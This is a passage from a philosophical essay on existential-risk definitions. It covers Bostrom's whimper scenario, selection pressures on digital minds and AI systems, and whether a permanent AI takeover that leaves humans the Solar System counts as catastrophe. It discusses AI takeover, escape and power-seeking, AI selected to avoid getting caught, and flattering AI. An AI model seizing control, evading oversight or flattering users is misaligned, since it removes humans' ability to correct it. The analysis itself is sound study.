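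Alternatively, the limit might apply only to the difference our own civilisation makes, with separate limits for good and bad things. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star gets halfway to the limit for good, and an equally bad place gets halfway to the limit for bad. If a civilisation settles 10²² stars and all but one go well, the good is close to its limit, but the single bad star cancels half of it. On this view, a future could be close to the best possible without a vast civilisation, but only if there were almost no suffering anywhere.

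The objection succeeds if we instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept this, but they find the view implausible. On this view, a future with millions of galaxies of misery exactly balanced by millions of galaxies of happiness would be no better than extinction, but adding one pleasant solar system would make it mostly great.

That result is strange, but the alternative has strange results too. If value keeps rising in proportion to resources, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. The paper acknowledges that this can seem fanatical. It also mostly sets aside views on which some futures can't be compared, which may be closer to how many people think. Its replies make the objection harder to sustain but don't refute it.

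The objection is weaker against the example of digital minds than against the argument about galaxies, because a world that mistreats nearly all of its inhabitants loses most of its possible value even if no one ever leaves the solar system.

### Improving a future that nobody can describe

MacAskill thinks we have almost no idea what the best future is, and that it would be a great mistake to commit to any particular vision now. He recommends aiming instead for *viatopia*, a condition from which society can steer itself towards the best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. In a viatopia, existential risk would be very low, people with many different moral views could flourish, and society would make major decisions carefully while many options were still open.

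This is a good answer to the worry that the project requires a blueprint, but people still need moral judgement to decide which options to keep open and when to stop deliberating. For example, a society that waited until everyone was certain before granting rights to digital minds might mistreat them for centuries.

A more serious objection is that nobody may be able to do much about any of this. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his position, and claims only that work on flourishing is about as important as work on survival. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* is a LessWrong summary of his essay with Moorhouse, and the summary's author says in the comments that the research is exploratory and its tractability is still unclear.

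Forethought replies that AI safety work also looked hopeless a decade ago, until people tried it. This precedent is a reason to investigate, but many other problems that looked hopeless turned out to be hopeless.

Some of the specific proposals are more persuasive. MacAskill suggests that the first laws on AI rights should expire unless legislators renew them. Intelsat, an international project that built the first global satellite communications network, similarly began under interim agreements, and its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years. Expiry dates would give people regular chances to correct a mistake about digital minds, though MacAskill notes that interest groups might spend a great deal fighting over each renewal.

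He would also like AI advisers to have good values of their own, so they could question a selfish request as a decent human adviser might. But he doubts companies will build AI systems that are uncertain about morality and motivated to do what is best, because companies want predictable products that avoid controversy.

### A flawed realisation that most people may want

In Bostrom's 2013 scheme, this future is a *flawed realisation* of the *unconsummated* kind if civilisation reaches technological maturity. In his 2002 scheme, it is a *shriek* if people or their machines become posthuman, and a *crunch* if they never do.

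In Ord's classification, such a future can be a *desired dystopia*, because most of its inhabitants are content. Permanent mistreatment of digital minds closely matches his example of an injustice that people never recognise. If those minds count as inhabitants, the dystopia is still *desired* when their designers made them like their treatment, but *enforced* when they hate it.

MacAskill and Trammell define "existential catastrophe" more narrowly than Bostrom, as a near-total loss of value this century. By their definition, a future worth 10% of the best feasible one counts as survival even if the other 90% is permanently lost, though Bostrom might call that loss dismal and irremediable. But if value rises in proportion to resources, a common-sense utopia that never left the solar system would achieve less than a billionth of what was possible. That might be close enough to zero to count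 as an existential catastrophe even by the narrower definition.

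## Competition that wears away what people value

A civilisation could also reach a very good state and then lose it slowly, without a war, a dictator or a rogue machine. In 2002, Bostrom called this outcome a "whimper". If advanced minds compete for resources, those that spend nothing on friendship, music or rest may grow slightly faster than the others, and over time the world could fill up with them even if nobody wanted that.

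*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) sets out the argument in detail. It rejects the "Panglossian" view that we can trust evolution to keep going in a good direction because it has gone from bacteria to humans. That progress may have depended heavily on luck. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, observers on the remaining planets would still see an unbroken run of progress in their past. And even if progress was inevitable so far, the conditions that made it so may not last.

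### Why digital minds might drop what we enjoy

Most people have far fewer children than they could. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and hardly anyone does. Children also take many years to grow up. For both reasons, the economy has long grown faster than the population, leaving people with income to spend on things that don't help them reproduce.

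Digital minds might not have that slack. An upload (a human mind on a computer) could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would start as an adult. Bostrom suggests such a population might double in days. Even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light couldn't keep acquiring resources that fast, so average income would fall until most minds could barely afford to keep running. Any mind that spent resources on pleasure would leave fewer copies.

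He describes two ways this might go. In one, minds stay conscious but do nothing except dull, intense work, because love, games and conversation no longer help anyone compete. In the other, uploads gradually outsource their mental functions. A mind that can buy arithmetic from a specialist program stops doing its own, then buys language too, and finally pays another program to run its personal life. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves fall behind. In the end there may be only specialised programs that trade with one another and feel nothing.

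Bostrom doesn't mind machines replacing biological humans, provided the machines are conscious and their welfare matters. He worries that the replacements might be more like companies, which are complex and productive but, most people assume, have no feelings beyond those of their staff. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he compares a society of such machines to a Disneyland without children.

Whether selection would remove consciousness depends on what consciousness is for, which nobody knows. Competition would preserve it if any system that plans and learns well is conscious, but might not if it is a quirk of human brains that uses a lot of resources. The hard-work scenario is also less clearly bad than it sounds. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an extract from the same book, warns against assuming that these workers would feel as we would in their place. Workers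 who loved the job might do it better, and the result would be a happy but very narrow world.

Art and play might also survive as ways of showing off. A peacock's tail is good evidence of health because a sick bird would struggle to carry it. Bostrom doubts that showing off would preserve much art or play. Many such displays evolved to attract mates, which uploads don't need, and a mind could let an auditor inspect it directly instead of relying on displays. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) gives a small hint that the form of competition matters. When AI agents in a simulation had to compete to survive, 9–14% of their actions were attacks, even under moderate pressure. When all the agents survived and competed for mates instead, the attacks stopped. But the agents were language models trained on human writing, so they may have been repeating what people write about courtship.

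### A small difference in growth

Suppose two lineages of digital minds each start with half of the world's wealth. One reinvests everything and grows by 5% a year. The other spends a little on enjoying life and grows by 4%. After *t* years, the slower lineage's share is

1 / [1 + (1.05 / 1.04)ᵗ]

| Years | Slower lineage's share | Its wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
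| 100 | 28% | about 50 times |
| 500 | 0.8% | about 330 million times |
| 1,000 | 0.007% | about 10¹⁷ times |

Because the slower lineage gets richer throughout, Bostrom distinguishes two ways a group can be outcompeted. It may lose its resources and die out, or it may survive while its share of all resources shrinks towards zero. He thinks both would be disasters, because even in the second case the faster group uses up matter and energy that could have supported good lives. The loss would also be very hard to reverse, since the only minds that wanted to reverse it would own almost nothing.

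The last column also shows that such a race can't continue for long, because no economy can grow 10¹⁷-fold on one planet. The lineages would eventually have to fight over the resources they had or find more.

### Burning the cosmic commons

The economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models colonists who land at "oases" such as stars, grow there for a while, and then launch "seeds" towards other oases. Nobody can enforce property rights over a star that nobody has reached, so each star goes to whoever arrives first. If the colonists' values vary enough and the race lasts long enough, the fastest travellers will dominate the frontier.

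Hanson finds that at the very edge of colonization, on average only one of the seeds launched from an oasis survives to found another colony. If one seed in a million survives, a colony has to launch a million. If colonies could launch enough for two to survive, some could leave earlier with fewer seeds and get ahead of the rest, and this would continue until no surplus was left. Colonists at the edge therefore have nothing to spare for any other purpose.

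Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fall behind but keep their ancestors' preferences rush to catch up instead of staying to build anything lasting. He mainly wanted to explain why we see no aliens, and suggested that a wave of such colonists could have passed long ago and left a large, quiet region around us. He acknowledges giving little attention to slower waves of colonists with different preferences, or to cooperation between colonies.

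Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the work on lock-in discussed earlier, thinks that colonists who care about more than expansion could keep up with those who don't. They can spread as fast as possible until they reach the most distant galaxies, and only then start using the resources for happy lives. Until then, they only need to carry an instruction to do so. A probe would already need enormous amounts of software and astronomical data, so the instruction might add a billionth to what it stores and slow it by about a trillionth. Over a journey of 10 billion light years, it would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year.

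The expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so the frontier is finite and a disadvantage that small has no time to build up, though it would be fatal if the race never ended. *Space races* adds that selection has fewer generations in which to act if colonists travel very long distances in each step, whereas Hanson assumes many short steps.

This answers Hanson well, as long as the patient colonists are there at the start and can defend what they reach. Even then, rivals who care only about expansion could take a large part of the universe. It answers Bostrom less well, because competition between minds in a crowded economy has no endpoint like reaching the last galaxy. There may never be a safe time for them to stop working and start enjoying themselves.

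Shulman's plan also depends on the probes keeping their goals for billions of years. Bostrom agrees that error-correcting codes could make copying almost perfect, but points out that minds also change when they learn, upgrade themselves or combine with others. He suggests a safety pact that lets a trusted copy of your earlier self undo changes you would not have approved of. This might work for individuals who want it, but exact copying also preserves bad values. If even a few of the first uploads care only about multiplying, their copies will too.

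### Natural selection among AI systems

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies a similar argument to AI systems developed from today's, rather than to uploaded minds, which nobody can create yet. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread more than others. Hendrycks argues that AI will meet all three conditions, because companies will use different systems, copy the successful ones and drop the rest.

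He expects the result to be "selfish" AI, meaning AI whose behaviour helps it spread at the expense of others, whatever its intentions. Lions that kill cubs fathered by rivals are selfish in this sense. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught, the second system has more options, so it will probably earn more, and other companies will copy it. AI generations could also be very short. If each one took an hour, the thousand rounds of growth in the table would take six weeks.

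Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI meets the three conditions but argue that these are only minimum requirements. Domestic animals meet them too, and breeders have often chosen the docile ones. AI developers can likewise choose which systems to copy. They also redesign systems in large leaps and borrow ideas from competitors, whereas biologists usually study gradual change within separate lineages. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry still calls selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, both digital and biological.

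*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive and inclined to flatter its users rather than dominate them. Hendrycks had already noted a gap in this kind of argument, because a product that only appears useful may sell just as well.

Both sides agree that AI would be dangerous if it reproduced without human supervision. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people choose which systems reproduce, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which this depends on the environment. Today's AI is much closer to the breeder scenario. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), training towards an objective is still the most prominent selection pressure on the leading systems, though competition after release could become more important. *A mathematical theory of evolution for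 self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that people will keep control at first, even when AI designs its successors, because people will decide which systems get computing power.

The breeder scenario would not necessarily prevent a whimper, because breeders can remove a valuable trait without meaning to if they select for something that conflicts with it. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an example. The researchers had 20 AI agents answer difficult arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on the same language model and differed only in their written instructions. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose instructions were an altered copy of a successful agent's.

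In one market, a wrong answer cost an agent 500 units, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (roughly, a word or part of a word) they wrote. A typical agent wrote about 310 tokens at first, so it lost about 210 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. The surviving agents had instructions not to show any working, such as "Silence is mandatory". Accuracy fell to 10%. Nobody had told the agents how the market worked, so they could not have been scheming to exploit it.

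In a third set of runs, where Pilgrim and colleagues replaced agents at random, accuracy did not fall. The experiment shows that a market can destroy a quality it never penalises, if that quality takes effort and earns nothing. Consciousness and play might be such qualities. But the market was unrealistic in one important way, because real customers who keep getting wrong answers usually go elsewhere. The experiment also used only one model and one kind of task.

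Selection might favour some concern for humans. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a mixture of self-directed behaviour and behaviour that benefits humans can grow faster in the long run than either alone. Under other conditions in the model, selection favours no alignment at all.

### Stopping the race

Bostrom proposes using taxes and subsidies to change what succeeds. In the example of the two lineages, a tax that took a fifth of the faster one's growth would reduce its growth rate to 4%, the same as the other's. He prefers this approach to a ban on outsourcing, because outsourcing would be very productive in some jobs and the proceeds could support minds that still enjoy life.

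A free market probably wouldn't preserve conscious, playful minds on its own. Even if millions of people wanted such minds to exist in the distant future, each might leave somebody else to pay for them. One country couldn't solve the problem with a tax either, because countries without the tax would outgrow it. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, or single top authority, could control evolution for long. It might be fairly modest, such as a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that enforces itself. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, similarly expects our descendants' character to depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

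A power strong enough to stop all competition could also become a permanent tyranny, as Bostrom acknowledges. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under absolute, centralised human control. This would give whoever held that control a great deal of power. A narrow agreement on which minds may copy themselves, and how fast, would be less dangerous than a world government with authority over everything, but somebody would still have to enforce it everywhere.

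Bostrom claims only that we have no good reason to be confident that the race won't happen. Shulman's argument makes a race in space look avoidable. A race in a crowded economy is harder to dismiss, because nobody has shown that the things we value would be useful enough to survive the competition there.

### Whimper, ephemeral realisation or subsequent ruination

In Bostrom's 2002 scheme, the gradual loss of what people value through competition is the standard example of a *whimper*. If competition has already narrowed life by the time posthumanity arrives, the outcome is instead a *shriek*.

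In the 2013 scheme, the loss of what people value through competition is usually a *flawed realisation* that is *ephemeral*, or *unconsummated* if minds have already lost consciousness by technological maturity.

The catastrophe would count as *subsequent ruination* only if the civilisation's prospects were good when it matured. Suppose a united civilisation keeps self-copying under control for ten million years, until one colony builds a self-copying AI that escapes and overruns the rest. That AI would have ruined a future that was going well. The line between the two classes is blurry, since people could trace almost any later disaster to some earlier weakness. A reasonable test is whether decay was already likely when the civilisation matured or required an unlucky accident.

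Ord's closest category is *unrecoverable dystopia*, normally an *undesired* one. If neither humans nor any descendants who count as humanity remain, it is *extinction*.

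## Does permanent disempowerment count as existential if humans survive?

Imagine that AI systems take control of the world without killing anyone. They take every other star within reach but leave humans the Solar System, where people live long, healthy lives and elect their own governments. Humans can never build a rival AI or influence what happens elsewhere.

People could agree on every fact about a future in which humans survive but are permanently disempowered, and still disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe. Such a future has none of the usual signs of disaster, so if it counts, it must be because humanity lost a better future it could have had.

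### What each definition implies

Greaves surveys definitions based on extinction, on value lost in fact, on expected value lost, on potential lost, and on purely descriptive facts.

The Solar System case is not existential under an extinction definition, because everyone is alive. Greaves's best version of this definition refers to intelligent, sentient life from Earth rather than the human species, so even the death of every human might not count if sentient machines survived. She considers such definitions too narrow because they leave out permanent dictatorships and collapses without recovery, which could be about as bad as extinction.

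Another option is to count any event that in fact destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value by asking how much the world would lose if humanity went painlessly extinct now. This compares the outcome with the future people would actually have had, which may be far from the best one imaginable. If humans would never have left the Solar System, the AI systems have taken nothing from them. Nobody could be certain at the time that the takeover was an existential catastrophe, because it would turn out not to have been one if the AI systems unexpectedly returned the galaxies a thousand years later.

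Greaves prefers a definition based on expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. An event is existential if it permanently removes a large fraction of humanity's expected value. Writing *E* for expected value, this means that

*E*(before) − *E*(after) > α × [*E*(before) − *E*(extinction)]

where α is the fraction that counts as large. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

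Suppose, for illustration, that extinction is worth 0, comfort in the Solar System 1, and a good future among the galaxies 100. If humanity had an even chance of the second or third outcome before the takeover, the expected value of its future was 50.5. A takeover that leaves humanity comfortable in the Solar System reduces that to 1, a loss of 98%, which is existential whether the threshold is 50% or 90%. If humanity had only a 2% chance of reaching the galaxies, and otherwise comfort in the Solar System, the expected value was 2.98 and the loss is 66%, which is existential at the 50% threshold but not at 90%. So someone who was already pessimistic about humanity's prospects has less reason to call the takeover existential.

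Expected value changes whenever people learn something, which complicates the definition. Suppose that people in the Solar System believe they will soon regain access to the stars, and discover in 2200 that they never will. Their expectations collapse in 2200, but the catastrophe happened when the AI took over. Greaves avoids counting the discovery as a second catastrophe by asking what an event would bring about, rather than what people would conclude from learning of it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that, on a careless version of the definition, learning that the universe is much smaller than we thought would be an existential catastrophe.

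Bostrom and Ord define existential catastrophe in terms of lost potential, so whether permanent disempowerment counts depends on what "potential" means. If it means the best future that is still possible, the Solar System case might not count, because the AI systems could always change their minds and give the galaxies back. Carlsmith points out that they could do this only in the sense that he could jump out of a window. Greaves gives the example of a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling. The best future is still possible under the dictatorship, but she thinks it should count as an existential catastrophe anyway.

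Potential could also mean the value we would expect if humanity always chose the best course of action. Greaves rejects this reading because many catastrophes are bad because people won't choose well. In the Solar System case, the reading also gives different answers depending on whether the AI systems are part of "humanity". If they are, the potential is intact, because the best course of action includes their using the galaxies well, but if they aren't, almost all of it is gone, because the humans can't get the galaxies back. Greaves concludes that potential makes most sense as another name for expected value.

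A purely descriptive definition would avoid these judgements. It might count any event after which humans can never reach 99% of the stars once available to them. The Solar System case would qualify, but we still wouldn't know whether it was bad. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves that a descriptive definition might have advantages, perhaps because some scientific settings discourage value judgements. Greaves isn't convinced, but she thinks adding a descriptive condition such as permanence can be useful. For example, if a sadist tortured an astronomical number of people for some decades before life returned to normal, this could destroy as much expected value as extinction without being permanent. In the Solar System case, the loss is permanent even if nobody suffers.

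### The case for counting it

Carlsmith argues that the permanent and unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans would very probably be an existential catastrophe. This is the last premise of a longer argument about what could happen by 2070:

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability, given the earlier premises |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build AI that plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
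| They will have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems will seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| The result will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%. The last premise makes little difference to the total, which would be 5.4% without it. If Carlsmith had put that premise at 50% instead of 95%, the total would have been 2.7%. His overall estimate had risen to more than 10% by May 2022.

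He arrives at 95% mainly because he sees little reason to expect misaligned AI to create a good future by default. If you program an AI to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will not lead it to see that it should try to win, or to reduce poverty, so he does not share the hope that all highly intelligent minds will discover what is right and pursue it. He finds it harder to judge whether intelligent agents would converge on cooperation out of self-interest. Still, intelligent and strategic humans have committed many atrocities, and he thinks it unwise to rely on far more powerful AI having a selfish reason to be nice. He mentions that the AI might be happy or partly aligned, which would reduce the loss, but he doesn't examine either possibility in detail.

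Carlsmith says he hasn't thought much about this premise, and his 95% covers every kind of misaligned takeover, including those that kill everyone. The figure should probably be lower for the Solar System case. AI that keeps humans comfortable has shown some concern for them, so it may care about other good things too. But this is weak evidence, because an AI with only very slight concern for humans could spare one star and still use all the others for something worthless.

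Nesov argues more directly that humans left with one star instead of a significant part of 4 billion galaxies have lost almost everything they could have had. He accepts that many people wouldn't call this "doom", but insists it is existential in Bostrom's sense. He also thinks the original meaning is worth keeping because it reminds people that decisions made in the next few years could affect the distant future.

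### How much one star is worth

If each of the 4 billion galaxies has about 100 billion stars, there are 4 × 10²⁰ stars within reach, and one star is about 2.5 parts in 10²¹ of the total. Its value depends on how value grows with resources. In this table, humans would have used every star well, and the AI systems create nothing of value with theirs.

| How value grows with the number of stars | Share of the possible value that one star provides |
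|---|---|
| In proportion to the number | 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ |
| With the square root of the number | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| One star is worth 1, and every doubling adds 1 | 1.4% |
| Value levels off, and one star gets halfway to the limit | 50% |
| Value levels off, and one star gets 99% of the way | 99% |

If value grows in proportion to resources, the exact threshold for an existential loss hardly matters. Even if the loss had to exceed 99.999%, being left with one star would qualify, because the remaining 0.001% would be 4 quadrillion stars. Doubts about whether humans would have reached the galaxies also matter little, because a one-in-a-million chance of using every star well would be worth as much as the certainty of using 400 trillion stars well.

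The Solar System case falls outside the definition only if value levels off early and almost completely as stars are added. It isn't enough for each extra star to add less than the one before, since that is true in the second and third rows and the loss there is still over 98%. The view that value levels off this way is respectable, though Moorhouse and MacAskill's replies to it count against most versions.

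Humans could live comfortably in the Solar System while the AI systems filled other galaxies with suffering minds. The future as a whole could then be worse than extinction.

### The case for leaving it out

The word "existential" suggests a threat to survival, which makes it an awkward label for disempowerment that humans survive. A general who calls a war existential for his country means that the country might be destroyed, not merely that it might be stopped from expanding. Greaves has some sympathy with this complaint. She thinks a different term for the broader idea would be ideal, and keeps "existential" only for continuity. Alternatively, she suggests, the broader idea does concern the existence of something, namely a flourishing future for humanity.

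The deeper objection is that the category combines outcomes that almost anyone would want to keep apart, and a new name wouldn't fix that. Suppose a policy lowers the risk of extinction from 20% to 10% but raises the probability of the Solar System case from 40% to 50%. The total probability of existential catastrophe stays at 60%, so a report that gave only the total would show no benefit. But with eight billion people alive, the policy prevents an average of 800 million deaths. This is a strong reason to report the two risks separately, though it doesn't show that the lost galaxies are unimportant.

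Critics also argue that people judge a future against what they have now. Since nobody has owned a galaxy, they say, a future without one is at worst a missed opportunity, whereas extinction takes away something everyone has. Nesov replies that humanity is the only intelligent life that we know of, and could take possession of the galaxies through ordinary engineering if it didn't give them up to AI.

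His reply is persuasive if humans would eventually have wanted the galaxies and managed to reach them. But a free civilisation might decide that travelling so far took too many resources, and it would be strange to call its flourishing members doomed. If the catastrophe is defined by the value actually lost, humanity would then have lost nothing to the AI systems. Someone who defines it by the best future still possible could disagree, because the takeover would have removed the civilisation's chance to change its mind.

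### AI systems as successors

Bostrom's "humanity" covers all intelligent life from Earth, and Ord's includes any new moral agents that we create. If the AI systems used the galaxies well, their takeover would not count as existential under either definition merely because humans were no longer in charge.

Greaves agrees that AI could replace humans as the dominant species without causing a catastrophe, provided it had the intelligence and sentience that make humans special. The AI might not need to be sentient itself if it created a great many other beings who lived well. The Solar System case could then be one of the better futures, since humans would live comfortably around the Sun while happy minds lived around all the other stars. If those minds achieved 60% of what humans would have achieved, the loss would be 40%, which is below both thresholds that Greaves considers reasonable.

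Some people welcome this prospect. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would be our descendants. Christiano has also argued that some unaligned AI could be morally valuable, but he separates the question of whether an AI deserves our sympathy from whether it would be a good successor. An AI may deserve sympathy because it can suffer or has interests of its own, and still be a bad successor because it would fill the universe with something worthless. A conscious machine that wants only paperclips might be an example.

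In *Levels of Doom*, Nesov warns that "successionists", people who want superintelligence for its own sake, may promise the public abundance and stability while caring little whether humans keep any power. They may even accept some risk of extinction. He argues that telling them extinction is bad will not persuade them, because they consider it unlikely and beside the point.

Showing that a good successor is possible is much easier than recognising one. An AI that wanted power would have every reason to appear kind. Carlsmith thinks that sharing power with AI may eventually be right, but stresses that people should choose it deliberately and with full understanding. He also thinks we hardly know how to identify which artificial systems deserve moral concern. Because worthy successors are possible, disempowerment isn't existential by definition, but their possibility gives us little reason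 to expect that an AI that seized control against our wishes would be worthy.

Under Bostrom's definition, the Solar System case is an existential catastrophe if the AI systems waste most of what they take and if value keeps growing well beyond what one star can support. If either condition fails, the case may be a great injustice or a lost opportunity without being an existential catastrophe.

### Does self-government matter in itself?

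So far, we have considered power only as a means of getting good outcomes. But people may value governing themselves even when somebody else would do it better. Most adults wouldn't let a wise guardian make all their important decisions, and refusing wouldn't necessarily be a mistake.

Greaves mostly discusses welfare, but she allows that a sufficiently large loss of some other kind of value could also be existential. If self-government is valuable enough, the Solar System case might qualify even if the AI systems used the galaxies very well. However, the humans in that case still elect their own governments. They have no say over the rest of the universe, but no human ever has. Their position resembles that of Liechtenstein's citizens, who run their own affairs but have almost no influence on world politics, which few people consider a catastrophe.

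A more troubling difference is that Liechtenstein has some protection from alliances and international law, whereas the humans would have only the goodwill of the AI systems. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that someone with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could become cruel at any time. By that standard, everyone in the Solar System would be permanently unfree, even if the AI systems never interfered.

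This seems a serious loss, but it is hard to call it comparable to extinction. Most people in history have lived under rulers they didn't choose, and nearly all of them would have preferred that to death. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar point using Bales's distinctions between kinds of disempowerment, many of which might fall well short of existential catastrophe. It adds that a leading theorem about power-seeking involves none of these kinds of disempowerment, so an AI could seek power in the theorem's sense out of a selfless desire to help humanity.

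Carlsmith worries that people might lose control before they are wise enough to decide what should happen next. His argument doesn't rely on a right to self-government, and he says humans have no deep right to power over the AI systems they build. On this view, self-government is valuable largely because it lets people correct mistakes. Losing power is therefore dangerous even if the AI's first decisions are good, because nobody could overrule it if it later went wrong.

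### If only people alive today count

Some philosophers hold *person-affecting* views, on which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody. On a simple version that counts only people alive today, the Solar System case may be wonderful. Those people would get excellent medicine and perhaps centuries of life, and losing access to other galaxies would disrupt very few of their plans. The people who would have lived in those galaxies never exist, so on this view nobody has wronged them.

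These views also distinguish between cases that look almost identical from a long-term perspective. A takeover could kill half of humanity and leave the survivors the Solar System, or it could kill nobody and leave everyone the Solar System. If value grows in proportion to resources, the difference in value between these outcomes is negligible, because both leave humans one star out of 4 × 10²⁰. But the first is much worse for the eight billion people alive now, because four billion of them die.

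Person-affecting views, which centre on existing people, also complicate the definition. Greaves assumes for simplicity that premature extinction would be enormously bad, and uses it to judge how bad other events must be to count as existential. She notes that it is less clear what a person-affecting view implies about extinction. If everyone alive chose to have no children and died peacefully in old age, there might be little wrong with the result on a simple view of this kind. Someone who accepts that view needs a different standard, and Greaves leaves open what it should be.

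These views can require great sacrifices for other people now alive, so they aren't selfish. But they are hard to combine with the concern for the long-term future that led philosophers to introduce the idea of existential catastrophe. If future people's lives don't matter, a permanent dictatorship that began in a hundred years wouldn't matter either.

### What the estimates measure

The disagreement affects how to interpret the best-known estimates of AI risk. AI Impacts, a project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks them how likely advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

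It is unclear whether the Solar System case belongs in the answer. The disempowerment is certainly permanent, but respondents have to decide for themselves whether a comfortable life can be "severe" disempowerment. Nesov gives comfortable disempowerment about 77%, so the same forecast would lead him to answer about 98% if he considered it severe and about 21% if he didn't.

According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts collected the answers for the newest round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The mean was 18.3% and the median had doubled to 10%. When the researchers combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Again, we can't tell whether respondents had become more worried about dying or about losing control.

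The survey has other limitations. Only about 10% of the 19,874 people invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published, so they predate the incidents of 2026.

Other writers who repeat such figures often leave out the disempowerment half of the question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a mean of 14.4% from the 2023 survey as the risk of "extinction" within 100 years, although the survey question also covered disempowerment. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) is more accurate in describing consequences "as serious as human extinction", but a reader could easily take this to mean extinction itself.

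Christiano tried to prevent this confusion in 2023 by giving separate figures for separate outcomes:

| Outcome | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% |
| Most humans die within 10 years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within the same period | 46% |

About 11 of the 20 percentage points for mass death come from takeovers, and the other 9 come from causes such as more destructive wars. That leaves an 11% chance of a takeover in which most people live. The 46% consists of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for other mass deaths, and 15% for other irreversible mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia. Subtracting the 20% for mass death leaves 26%, so more than half of the futures that Christiano considered irreversibly damaged are ones that most people survive. (He warned that these were rough guesses that changed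 from day to day.)

Christiano's care did little to prevent confusion. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists his 46% estimate among those it introduces as extinction risks, though it adds that definitions of "doom" vary. The headline of TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* gives a 50% chance of doom, based on a podcast in which he also put the chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead at 10–20%. A reader could in good faith cite his p(doom) as 11%, 20%, 22%, 46% or 50%.

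In September 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This is more urgent than his earlier position. Although the headline refers to extinction, the quoted warning is about loss of control, which could happen without anyone dying.

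Other experts have given estimates for extinction alone. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In video interviews described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. The interviewers admit that their sample is unrepresentative. The SMARTmania article also gives the AI Impacts average of 18%, but that average is for a broader question, so we can't use it to judge how far Irving's estimate is from the typical researcher's.

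Research papers use "p(doom)" inconsistently too. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains it as the risk of human extinction, while the Wikipedia article it cites refers to existentially catastrophic outcomes. The paper also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave 10–25% for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could describe a war from which humanity eventually recovers. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) defines P(doom) as the probability that AI will destroy humanity. In one of its survival stories, extremely powerful AI doesn't destroy humanity because its goals prevent it from doing so. The Solar System case fits that description, so what Nesov counts as an existential catastrophe could be a success by this definition.

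Polls can easily separate these outcomes. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults about destruction and loss of control in separate questions, as SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports. 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought the same of AI becoming too advanced for humans to control. So at least 10% of respondents considered loss of control likely without considering destruction likely. YouGov didn't ask whether the loss of control would be permanent.

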